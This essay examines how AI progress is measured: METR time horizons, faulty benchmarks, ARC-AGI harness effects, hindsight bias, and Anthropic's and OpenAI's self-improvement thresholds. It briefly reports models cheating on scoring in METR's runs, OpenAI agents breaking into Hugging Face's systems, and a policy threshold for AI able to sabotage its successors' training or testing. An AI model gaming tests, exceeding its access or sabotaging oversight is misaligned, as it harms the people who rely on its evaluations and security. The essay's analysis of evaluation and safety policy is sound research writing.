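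If the period starts at a known change in methods, as Epoch AI's does with reasoning models, the reason for choosing that start date doesn't depend on the scores. This approach is still easy to abuse, because AI has had so many notable events that someone who has already seen the chart can usually find one near the bend.

Choosing the period before seeing the results prevents this, but the period may still be unusual. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, for example, compared recent progress with that from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. By Epoch AI's estimate, however, nearly all of METR's baseline period falls after progress had sped up, which could make later progress look slower.

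Forecasters can also report several periods and check each on past data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits one trend from 2019 and another from 2023. It also fits a trend to models from before coding agents took off and compares its predictions with the models that followed. This check exposes rules that would already have failed, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot validate the future path. Reporting several periods also leaves a range, such as 43 to 209 hours, within which decision-makers must still choose.

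For forecasts of a year or two, starting the past period at a known change in methods seems the best compromise, provided that the forecaster also gives the long-run rate and says how many models each rate is based on. For forecasts of a decade, the long-run rate deserves more weight, because methods could change several times and nobody knows whether those changes will speed progress up or slow it down.

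### Where the task suite runs out

A reference period cannot include the newest models if the tests can't measure them. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models with horizons that long out of its trends. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours. By early 2026, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated.

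To locate the point of 50% success, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as ones it usually completes. When a model fails few of the long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on its results on the short ones. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The few real failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

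Other reasonable choices have similar effects. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. A rough correction for such errors gives 7 hours 38 minutes. Each of these changes lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by between a third and three quarters of a doubling, while the estimates for earlier models mostly change less. This is a noticeable part of the growth in a trend that covers only a year or two.

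Cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, makes the problem worse. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 24 times the lowest, a difference of over four and a half doublings. Even at the fastest rate in METR's table, that is more than a year of progress.

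In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

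Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer time horizons, but the measured growth may depend on which tasks it adds. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length as it has so far. If 100-hour tasks are only slightly harder than 30-hour tasks, for example, a small gain in ability could roughly triple a model's measured horizon.

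## When tests and definitions change along the way

METR's growth rates shifted when it expanded its task suite, and other measures of AI progress have the same weakness. Researchers replace tests that AI has solved, fix faulty tests, and run the same test under different conditions. People also change their minds about what counts as intelligence. Any of these changes can make the progress between two dates look larger or smaller than it was.

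### Replacing a test that AI has solved

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 with puzzles made of coloured grids. A test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and that a new technique reached 53.5% in 2024. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, up from 30 seconds. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. Entrants had limited computing power, so these scores understate what frontier models could do.

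ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. The best frontier model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one revealed. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level AI, which the foundation calls "definitionally a moving target". According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version is supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

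AI systems therefore start with low scores on each new version by design. The best score fell from over 50% on ARC-AGI-1 to 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, though no system got worse. This design also partly explains the fast rise that follows, since a score near zero has plenty of room to rise. On ARC-AGI-1, competition scores took four years to go from 20% to 53.5%, while on ARC-AGI-3 the best model went from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in about six months. Comparing these rates doesn't measure how much AI progress has sped up, because the tests differ in difficulty and the early entrants had far fewer resources.

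The foundation had another reason to replace the older puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. The colours show that the model knew the format, but not how much this raised its score. A developer could also use a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the results. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

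### Correcting a faulty test

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath turned out to have far more mistakes than its makers thought. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review each problem, and a further check of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* allowed for errors in 10% of problems, five times as many as were known, and concluded that another 20% were likely out of reach for models at the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

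Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set, released in June. Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some problems that had looked too hard for AI models probably just had wrong answers in the key. Better models helped find the errors.

Scores from before and after a benchmark is corrected can't be compared directly. Suppose the answer key is wrong for a third of the problems, an old model scores 20% with that key, and a new model scores 60% after the correction. The gain seems to be 40 points. But the old model got 30% of the sound problems right, and if it would do equally well on the repaired ones, the real gain is only 30 points. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore did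 little harm to comparisons between models, but more to comparisons of scores over time.

SWE-bench Verified had errors that pushed scores both up and down. Each task describes a problem in a real software project, and automated tests check whether a model's change to the code fixes it. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score then rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

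OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models may have been approaching the highest score the faulty test allowed rather than the limit of their ability.

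But some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its reasoning showed that it remembered the detail missing from the task from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

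OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 27.4% of the tasks are broken, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of all tasks. One likely reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of tasks. An audit that examines only a model's failures, as the one in February did, would tend to miss this fault and so overstate models' abilities.

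### Changing the conditions

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each state of the game, sends its moves back and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning to none.

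The dispute over these conditions began with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that this is how people use its models. The foundation had planned to keep such aids out of its official scores, because it wanted to compare models on equal terms and not reward clever harness design, but it now publishes both results.

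Either harness is a reasonable way to test a model, but a comparison over time has to use the same one for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness, an apparent gain of 92 points. When both models are tested on the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, still very large for two models released within a few months of each other.

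Scores from outside the official leaderboard complicate the comparison. A table in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists 99.99% for the older GPT-5.5 with a provider adapter, although OpenAI gives that model's official score as 0.4%. The two figures don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that almost the whole rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra could come from software. The higher figure is self-reported and comes from the public games, which are easier and on which a program that replays human moves scores 100%. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 38.3% for a newer model on the same games.

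Even the human standard depends on how the foundation calculates scores. It divides a good human player's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that needs twice as many moves gets 25% for that level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games by this measure. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

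The line between a model and the software around it (its harness) also moves. Researchers first got language models to reason step by step with techniques from outside the model, and OpenAI later built this into o1. If we compare "the model alone" before and after that change, the later model includes something that would once have counted as part of the harness.

### Changing what counts as intelligence

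People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Skycak's *The Cycle of AI* describes this decade by decade. Around 1960, a program that searched through possible actions to reach a goal counted as AI, but by about 1970 people saw it as mere search. Second Thoughts describes the same cycle for language models. They succeeded at imitating people in conversation, and critics dismissed this as "stochastic parrotry".

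Disputes about whether AGI has arrived follow a similar pattern, partly because the term was never precise. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that even people who define AGI as AI that matches humans at most tasks can disagree about which tasks and which humans. When Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The foundation had not changed its standard, since it had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

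*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* supports its prediction partly with AI's weaknesses on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which it describes as deliberately low bars. Someone can consistently hold that AI must pass such a test to count as generally intelligent and that passing is not enough. But once AI passes, that person has one less reason to be sceptical and should say so.

Some definitions of progress can exclude large advances. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including generalization, reliability and learning from little data, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. By that standard, the whole development from GPT-2 to models that solve open mathematics problems doesn't count as progress. These six problems may be what stands between AI and AGI, but the claim is hard to test without a way to measure progress on them.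 ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress on one of the six, generalization.

Redefining the goal can exaggerate progress as easily as hide it. Suppose researchers choose five tests in 2024, and the best model scores 10% on each. Two years later, the best model scores 90% on two of them and 20% on the other three, an average gain of 38 points. Someone who decides that the two nearly solved tests never required intelligence, and drops them, finds a gain of only 10 points. Counting only those two tests gives a gain of 80. Hanson's rule of judging fields as people conceived of them twenty years earlier helps prevent the overestimate, and keeping solved tests in the average helps prevent the underestimate.

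### Remembering what one expected

Anyone who judges progress by what they used to expect relies on memory, and people misremember their expectations once they know the outcome. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) describes an experiment on this hindsight bias. Before US President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They did not know that they would have to recall these numbers. After the trip, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to give the same probabilities again, reconstructing any they had forgotten, and then to mark which outcomes they thought had happened.

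When students believed an outcome had happened, about three quarters of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. A line fitted to the typical answers suggests that students who had given such an outcome a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61%. The bias was much weaker for outcomes students believed had not happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving these lower probabilities than they had, which is little more than would be expected by chance.

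Later research suggests that hindsight bias is general and hard to avoid. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers about it, with evidence from around the world and from young and old people. A CIA (1999) chapter for intelligence analysts reports that when experimenters briefed one group on the bias and asked them to compensate for it, the group still showed it.

These experiments were not about AI, and students guessing about a state visit differ from researchers thinking about their own field. But people who judge AI progress must often look back over decades, not months, and few wrote down numerical estimates at the start. Someone who now finds it natural that AI can write programs may remember half expecting it, and so underestimate the advance. Hanson's survey and Aaronson's thought experiment about today's news both depend on memories that are twenty years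 old.

Fischhoff and Beyth also point out that an outcome can be a good reason to revise one's beliefs. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and the first four are split evenly. Blue then has a 50% chance on the fifth draw. If the fifth ball is blue, the person should conclude that blue was somewhat more likely than that, but shouldn't claim to have thought so all along. Similarly, a person may learn from a machine's success that a test was easier than it looked, as long as they admit that they used to think it was hard.

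### When it is fair to change the test

The best reason to change a test is that a machine has passed it without the ability that the test was meant to detect. The program Racter is a clear example. Its published book of fiction, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984), is 120 pages of stories, aphorisms, poems and imagined conversations. In one passage, a jackal skips about "happily and sloppily" as it watches a crow, while the narrator fantasizes about what the jackal expects. Anyone who had named a published work of fiction as a milestone for AI would have been thinking of a writer who can invent a plot and keep track of it. Second Thoughts therefore proposes a stricter milestone, a good novel with conventional merits, written without significant human help.

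One reply is that people can always find such a reason afterwards. Once they understand how a program works, they can say that it only searches, or only predicts the next word. If that were enough to disqualify a program, no machine that people understood could ever pass a test of intelligence.

An objection that names something the machine still cannot do is more convincing than "It is only statistics," which gives people nothing to test. Racter could not have written a coherent novel, and a chess program cannot reason about anything except chess. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, Second Thoughts objected that it lacked the memory and the sustained, reliable reasoning that a lawyer needs. Anyone can test later models for these abilities, and the objection no longer holds if they have them.

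A harder case is the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which programs must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences whose meaning depends on common sense. The AI researcher Anthony Cohn explains that its designers wanted questions that programs could not answer with statistics from large collections of text, but statistical methods did far better than anyone expected. This could mean that the test was flawed, or that such methods can capture more of what people call understanding than the designers believed. Only other tests of common sense could show which is true, and until then the high score should count as some evidence of progress.

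The CIA chapter suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would have been surprising. For AI tests, a similar question is whether a failure would have counted as evidence that the machine lacked the ability. Anyone who would have said yes should give at least some weight to a pass. It also helps to ask whether people would meet the new standard. The foundation requires that two of ten people finish each ARC-AGI-3 game, which keeps its tests from becoming too hard for every human, although an average player may still score well below the maximum.

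### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against hindsight is to write down criteria and predictions in advance, as the essay *Hindsight bias* recommends. But good criteria are hard to write, and some stop working as AI improves. Second Thoughts considered measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it could handle. But once AI can handle a request, someone will use it to do so, and the request will leave the list. Only requests that AI can't handle will remain, so the score will stay near zero however good AI becomes. A fixed set of old requests would avoid this, but Second Thoughts warned that their solutions might end up in training data. OpenAI later found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, which is a fixed set of this kind.

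When a test changes, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same models for a while. The overlap shows how much of a change in scores comes from the test, and makes it possible to link benchmarks statistically. The same method would help when the US Census Bureau changes its question about firms' use of AI. But the old test may be too easy for current models and the new one too hard for earlier ones, and the testing is expensive. The twelve scores that ARC Prize published for Astra, covering six reasoning settings on each of two harnesses, cost about $359,000.

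Rerunning old models on a new test gives a direct comparison, and Epoch AI did this with a selection of notable models after it corrected FrontierMath. This works only while the old models are still available. METR, for instance, could not retest its three oldest models on its new tasks. Researchers also have to choose a harness, the software that runs around the model. Testing an old model with a modern harness shows what it could have done with better support, while testing it with the original harness shows what people could get from it at the time. The difference between the two results is progress in software.

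Independent judges reduce the temptation to change a standard when the result is unwelcome. Companies have an interest in high scores and may also be closely involved in the tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, though Epoch AI discloses both facts. But independent judges can still make mistakes. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release and missed many faults that larger groups later found. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, people marked 249 tasks as broken, while a review that relied mainly on AI agents marked 200.

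Judges often keep a test secret so that its answers don't end up in training data, but then outsiders cannot check what a score means. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* gives the example of a score that rises from 30% to 60%. Readers who cannot see the problems can't tell whether the new model reasons at the level of a researcher or many of the problems were easier than they looked.

### A forecasting question with fixed rules

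The forecasting site Metaculus asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and its rules show what can happen when nobody changes the criteria. A single system must meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Why it has aged badly |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a conversation test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A judge can expose a system by asking for something that its developer has told it to refuse |
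| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge | Statistical methods did unexpectedly well on such questions |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Models learn from enormous collections of text, and outsiders usually cannot check what these contain |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Developers have little commercial reason to run the test |

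Observers disagreed about which condition AI would take longest to meet. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that it would be the conversation test, because that is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. The software researcher Andy Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially trained version of GPT-4 could meet the first three conditions, but thought it was much too slow to play the game in real time. According to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus forecast once stood at 18 October 2025, but Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026.

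The rules did prevent anyone from making the criteria harder, but the question now measures something different from what most people would expect from its title. A system could be far more capable than the question's writers imagined and still not count, because its training data included too many SAT exams or because nobody had tested it on an old video game. The forecast is for the date when someone has shown that a system meets all four conditions, which could be years after AI becomes weakly general in any ordinary sense.

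If Metaculus rewrote the question's rules now, forecasts made before and after the change would be about different events. It could instead keep the current question and open another with better rules. People could then compare the two forecasts while both questions are open, just as researchers can compare scores on an old and a new test. The site already hosts questions with other definitions of general AI, so forecasters who cite one of its dates should say which definition the date is based on.

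## Safety thresholds defined by past rates of progress

Metaculus left its rules for "weakly general" AI unchanged, and they became outdated. AI companies often rewrite the rules in their safety policies. Anthropic, for example, published three different definitions of a dangerous acceleration in AI progress between February and July 2026.

Most thresholds in these policies describe something a model can do, such as helping a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. When a threshold is instead defined by an acceleration in AI progress, the danger is the speed itself. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that new capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for its current oversight practices to identify and reduce them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that automating AI research could make all the other threats it lists, including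 biological weapons, develop very quickly.

The people who test models and build safeguards have learned to do so at the pace of recent years. A threshold set at a multiple of that pace gives a rough idea of how much less time they would have. Companies can also use it without predicting how an acceleration will happen. AI could speed up research by writing code, choosing better experiments, or in some way nobody has thought of. A test of one of these skills could miss the others, but all of them would show up in the pace of progress.

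### Effective compute

To say that progress has doubled, a company needs a unit of progress. One candidate is effective compute, which METR defined in 2025 for a survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer, better one is the number of times more computation the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms of their own time. The definition assumes they had about three months to adapt to the larger scale. For example, if the newer model used twice the computation, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

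Nobody can run this experiment for models that are far apart, because it would mean training an old design with perhaps thousands of times its original computation. It is also unclear when two models have "the same performance". Since perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would judge the relative economic value of the models. Their judgments would cover more of what people care about, but they would be opinions rather than measurements.

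Partly for these reasons, estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. The table combines these estimates with the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training computation that Anthropic assumed in 2024. The middle row uses Anthropic's own estimate for algorithms and other improvements.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute, one year | Growth over two such years | How many normal years a 1,000-fold year equals |
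|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13-fold | 160-fold | 2.7 |
| 8.4-fold | 35-fold | 1,200-fold | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | 250-fold | 64,000-fold | 1.2 |

If effective compute grew 1,000-fold in a year, the rate of progress would be far more than double the lowest estimate of the past rate, but only about a quarter above the highest. A company can reduce this problem by measuring the old and new periods the same way, because some errors then cancel out. But this is difficult when the sources of progress change. A method designed for pretraining may work well for 2020 but miss much of what reinforcement learning added by 2026.

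### Anthropic's doubling

In October 2024, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research that a model would cross by either fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or causing a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The second condition required the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

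The figure of 35 is the product of three estimates. Training computation grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, added a factor of three. The first two figures come from research by Epoch AI, but Anthropic calls the third an "informal estimate". In the same policy, Anthropic says it has no metric for the effect of such improvements and instead counts the months since the last full round of tests. Without the factor of three, the baseline would be about 12-fold a year and the threshold about 140-fold, roughly a ninth of its actual level.

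Anthropic warned at the time that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that it might switch to another measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, drops the term from its threshold, which is now the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The reference period is the same, but the new wording has no unit or number. It makes clear that the model must cause the speedup. Doubling the pace just by buying far more chips would have met the numerical test of 2024, but would not meet this one.

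Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April and dropped the fixed reference period. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

Version 3.1 also clarifies that the rate that should double is that of progress in the overall capabilities of AI, not the productivity of researchers, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute must grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

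If AI tools double the rate of algorithmic progress in this example, algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. If computation still grows threefold, effective compute grows 27-fold, which is only one and a half years' worth of progress at the usual rate. Two years' worth would be 81-fold growth, and algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach it, which normally takes three years. AI would therefore have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate.

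Making researchers twice as productive might not even double algorithmic progress, because they also need computers for their experiments. So even if AI lets Anthropic's staff write twice as much code, the company could still be far from this threshold.

The other way to cross the threshold also became harder. In 2024, it was enough for a model to do the job of one entry-level researcher. Anthropic removed this condition in version 3.0. Version 3.1 introduced a new one, which requires models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. This condition doesn't depend on past progress, so a company could meet it before progress had sped up, for example if its models could do all the research but it hadn't yet put them to work.

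### Observed progress and progress without AI's help

The counterfactual rate is the rate at which AI would have progressed without help from AI tools. Nobody can observe it, because companies do use these tools. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the comparison with this rate but adds one with the historical record. To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it observed before AI contributed significantly. That earlier rate must have lasted for at least three model generations.

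To see how the definitions differ, suppose that AI progressed at a steady 10 units a year before AI tools began to affect that rate, and that the policies' other conditions are met whenever AI has doubled the pace.

| What happens | Rate without AI tools | Actual rate | October 2024 (numerical test) | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools double the pace | 10 | 20 | crossed | crossed | crossed |
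| Other sources of progress weaken, and AI tools make up for it | 5 | 10 | not crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| Companies double the pace by spending much more | 20 | 20 | crossed | not crossed | not crossed |

The second case led Anthropic to change the rule. The company explained in its changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but the pace may well stay the same if the factors that slow progress keep offsetting the help from AI.

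This makes sense if the main concern is how much time people have to prepare. At 10 units a year, they have as much time as before. But the balance may not last. If the chip shortage eased and the other sources of progress recovered to 10 units a year, AI tools that double the pace would raise it to 20, even if the tools had not improved. A company that had measured only the overall pace would have little warning.

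In the second case, AI would also be responsible for half the progress, so people might understand less about how their newest models were developed. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this concern with a separate threshold that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. It covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage the training or testing of their successors.

Version 3.4 also leaves Anthropic to decide when AI's contributions became significant. On Epoch AI's index, doubling the earlier rate requires about 16 points a year if the reference period ends in April 2024, and about 30 if it includes the faster years since. The policy doesn't define a model generation either, so three models released in quick succession during an unusually fast period could raise the threshold.

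Version 3.4 is strictly harder to satisfy than version 3.1, because it keeps the old comparison and adds another. It also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration", while version 3.1 required only that it could do so. Readers may reasonably be suspicious when a company raises its own threshold as its models approach it. But the earlier wording had a real gap in how it handled steady progress. Anthropic also published its reasons for the change and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

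### OpenAI's fivefold acceleration

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The threshold therefore measures productivity against a past baseline, while Anthropic decided against using productivity as its measure.

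OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at fully automated AI research and gives two signs that a model has reached it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a model that can cause a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can do so "sustainably for several months". Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough.

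OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. The actual dates are compatible with several other lengths for that step.

| Start | End | Time between | One-fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 for developers, December 2024 | o3 released, April 2025 | 17 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| o1-preview released, September 2024 | o3 released, April 2025 | 31 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
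| o1-preview released, September 2024 | o3 announced, December 2024 | 14 weeks | 2.8 weeks |

If OpenAI made a step of this size every five weeks, it would cross the threshold according to the second row but not the others. Only the interval in the third row lies entirely in 2024, the year the framework specifies. Release dates are also a poor guide to how long the work took. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or delay a release for safety tests, which would make its progress look slower than it was.

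The size of the step is uncertain too. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores about 4.4 points more than o1, but the 90% interval for o1's score alone puts the gap between 3.4 and 6.2 points. A 4.4-point step every four weeks would add about 57 points a year, roughly four times the recent rate.

A fivefold acceleration is much more extreme than a doubling, especially when measured in effective compute. At Anthropic's estimated baseline of 35-fold growth a year, fitting two years of growth into one would multiply effective compute by about 1,200, while fitting in five years of growth would multiply it by about 50 million.

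The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes a level at which AI has helped make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It gives no numerical threshold, so the company has to decide which historical period to use and how large an increase is substantial.

OpenAI may soon replace the wording of its self-improvement thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the existing thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of advanced training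 runs before continuing them, and said a framework for this was still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave an overview of the company's safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published new thresholds for self-improvement, so the wording from April 2025 is probably still in force.

A Critical rating does not have to stop a model permanently. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards within days of announcing its Critical rating. If a model reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the company might likewise halt development only until it judged its safeguards sufficient.

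### Whether the thresholds would give enough warning

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold threshold takes effect too late. If "several months" means six, the world would see two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before OpenAI had to act. The post puts the total at about three years, including progress made while the pace was rising towards fivefold. OpenAI's leading indicator, an AI that is better than human research scientists, could take effect earlier, but it is also a late sign.

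This objection applies less to Anthropic, which has chosen a lower multiple and can act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. However, a forecast of rapid acceleration is easy to dispute, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer to wait for the data.

The post objects that OpenAI's threshold can't be measured. If so, the threshold fits poorly with the company's own framework, which says that OpenAI monitors a capability this closely only if it can build or adopt tests that track the potential for severe harm.

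The post instead proposes that OpenAI should halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold is much more specific, but METR's tasks in early 2026 could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. It would also base the decision on AI's performance on test tasks, which may not determine how much AI speeds up research.

In a 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The survey defined this as effective compute growing as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

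When the participants then supposed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the typical participant still thought that progress would probably not triple. Learning that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long research tasks barely changed their estimates, because many already expected this by 2027. The survey was tiny, and its participants made their forecasts before the rapid progress of 2026. Still, it supports measuring the pace of progress directly, since people can agree on what AI can do but disagree about how much it will speed up research.

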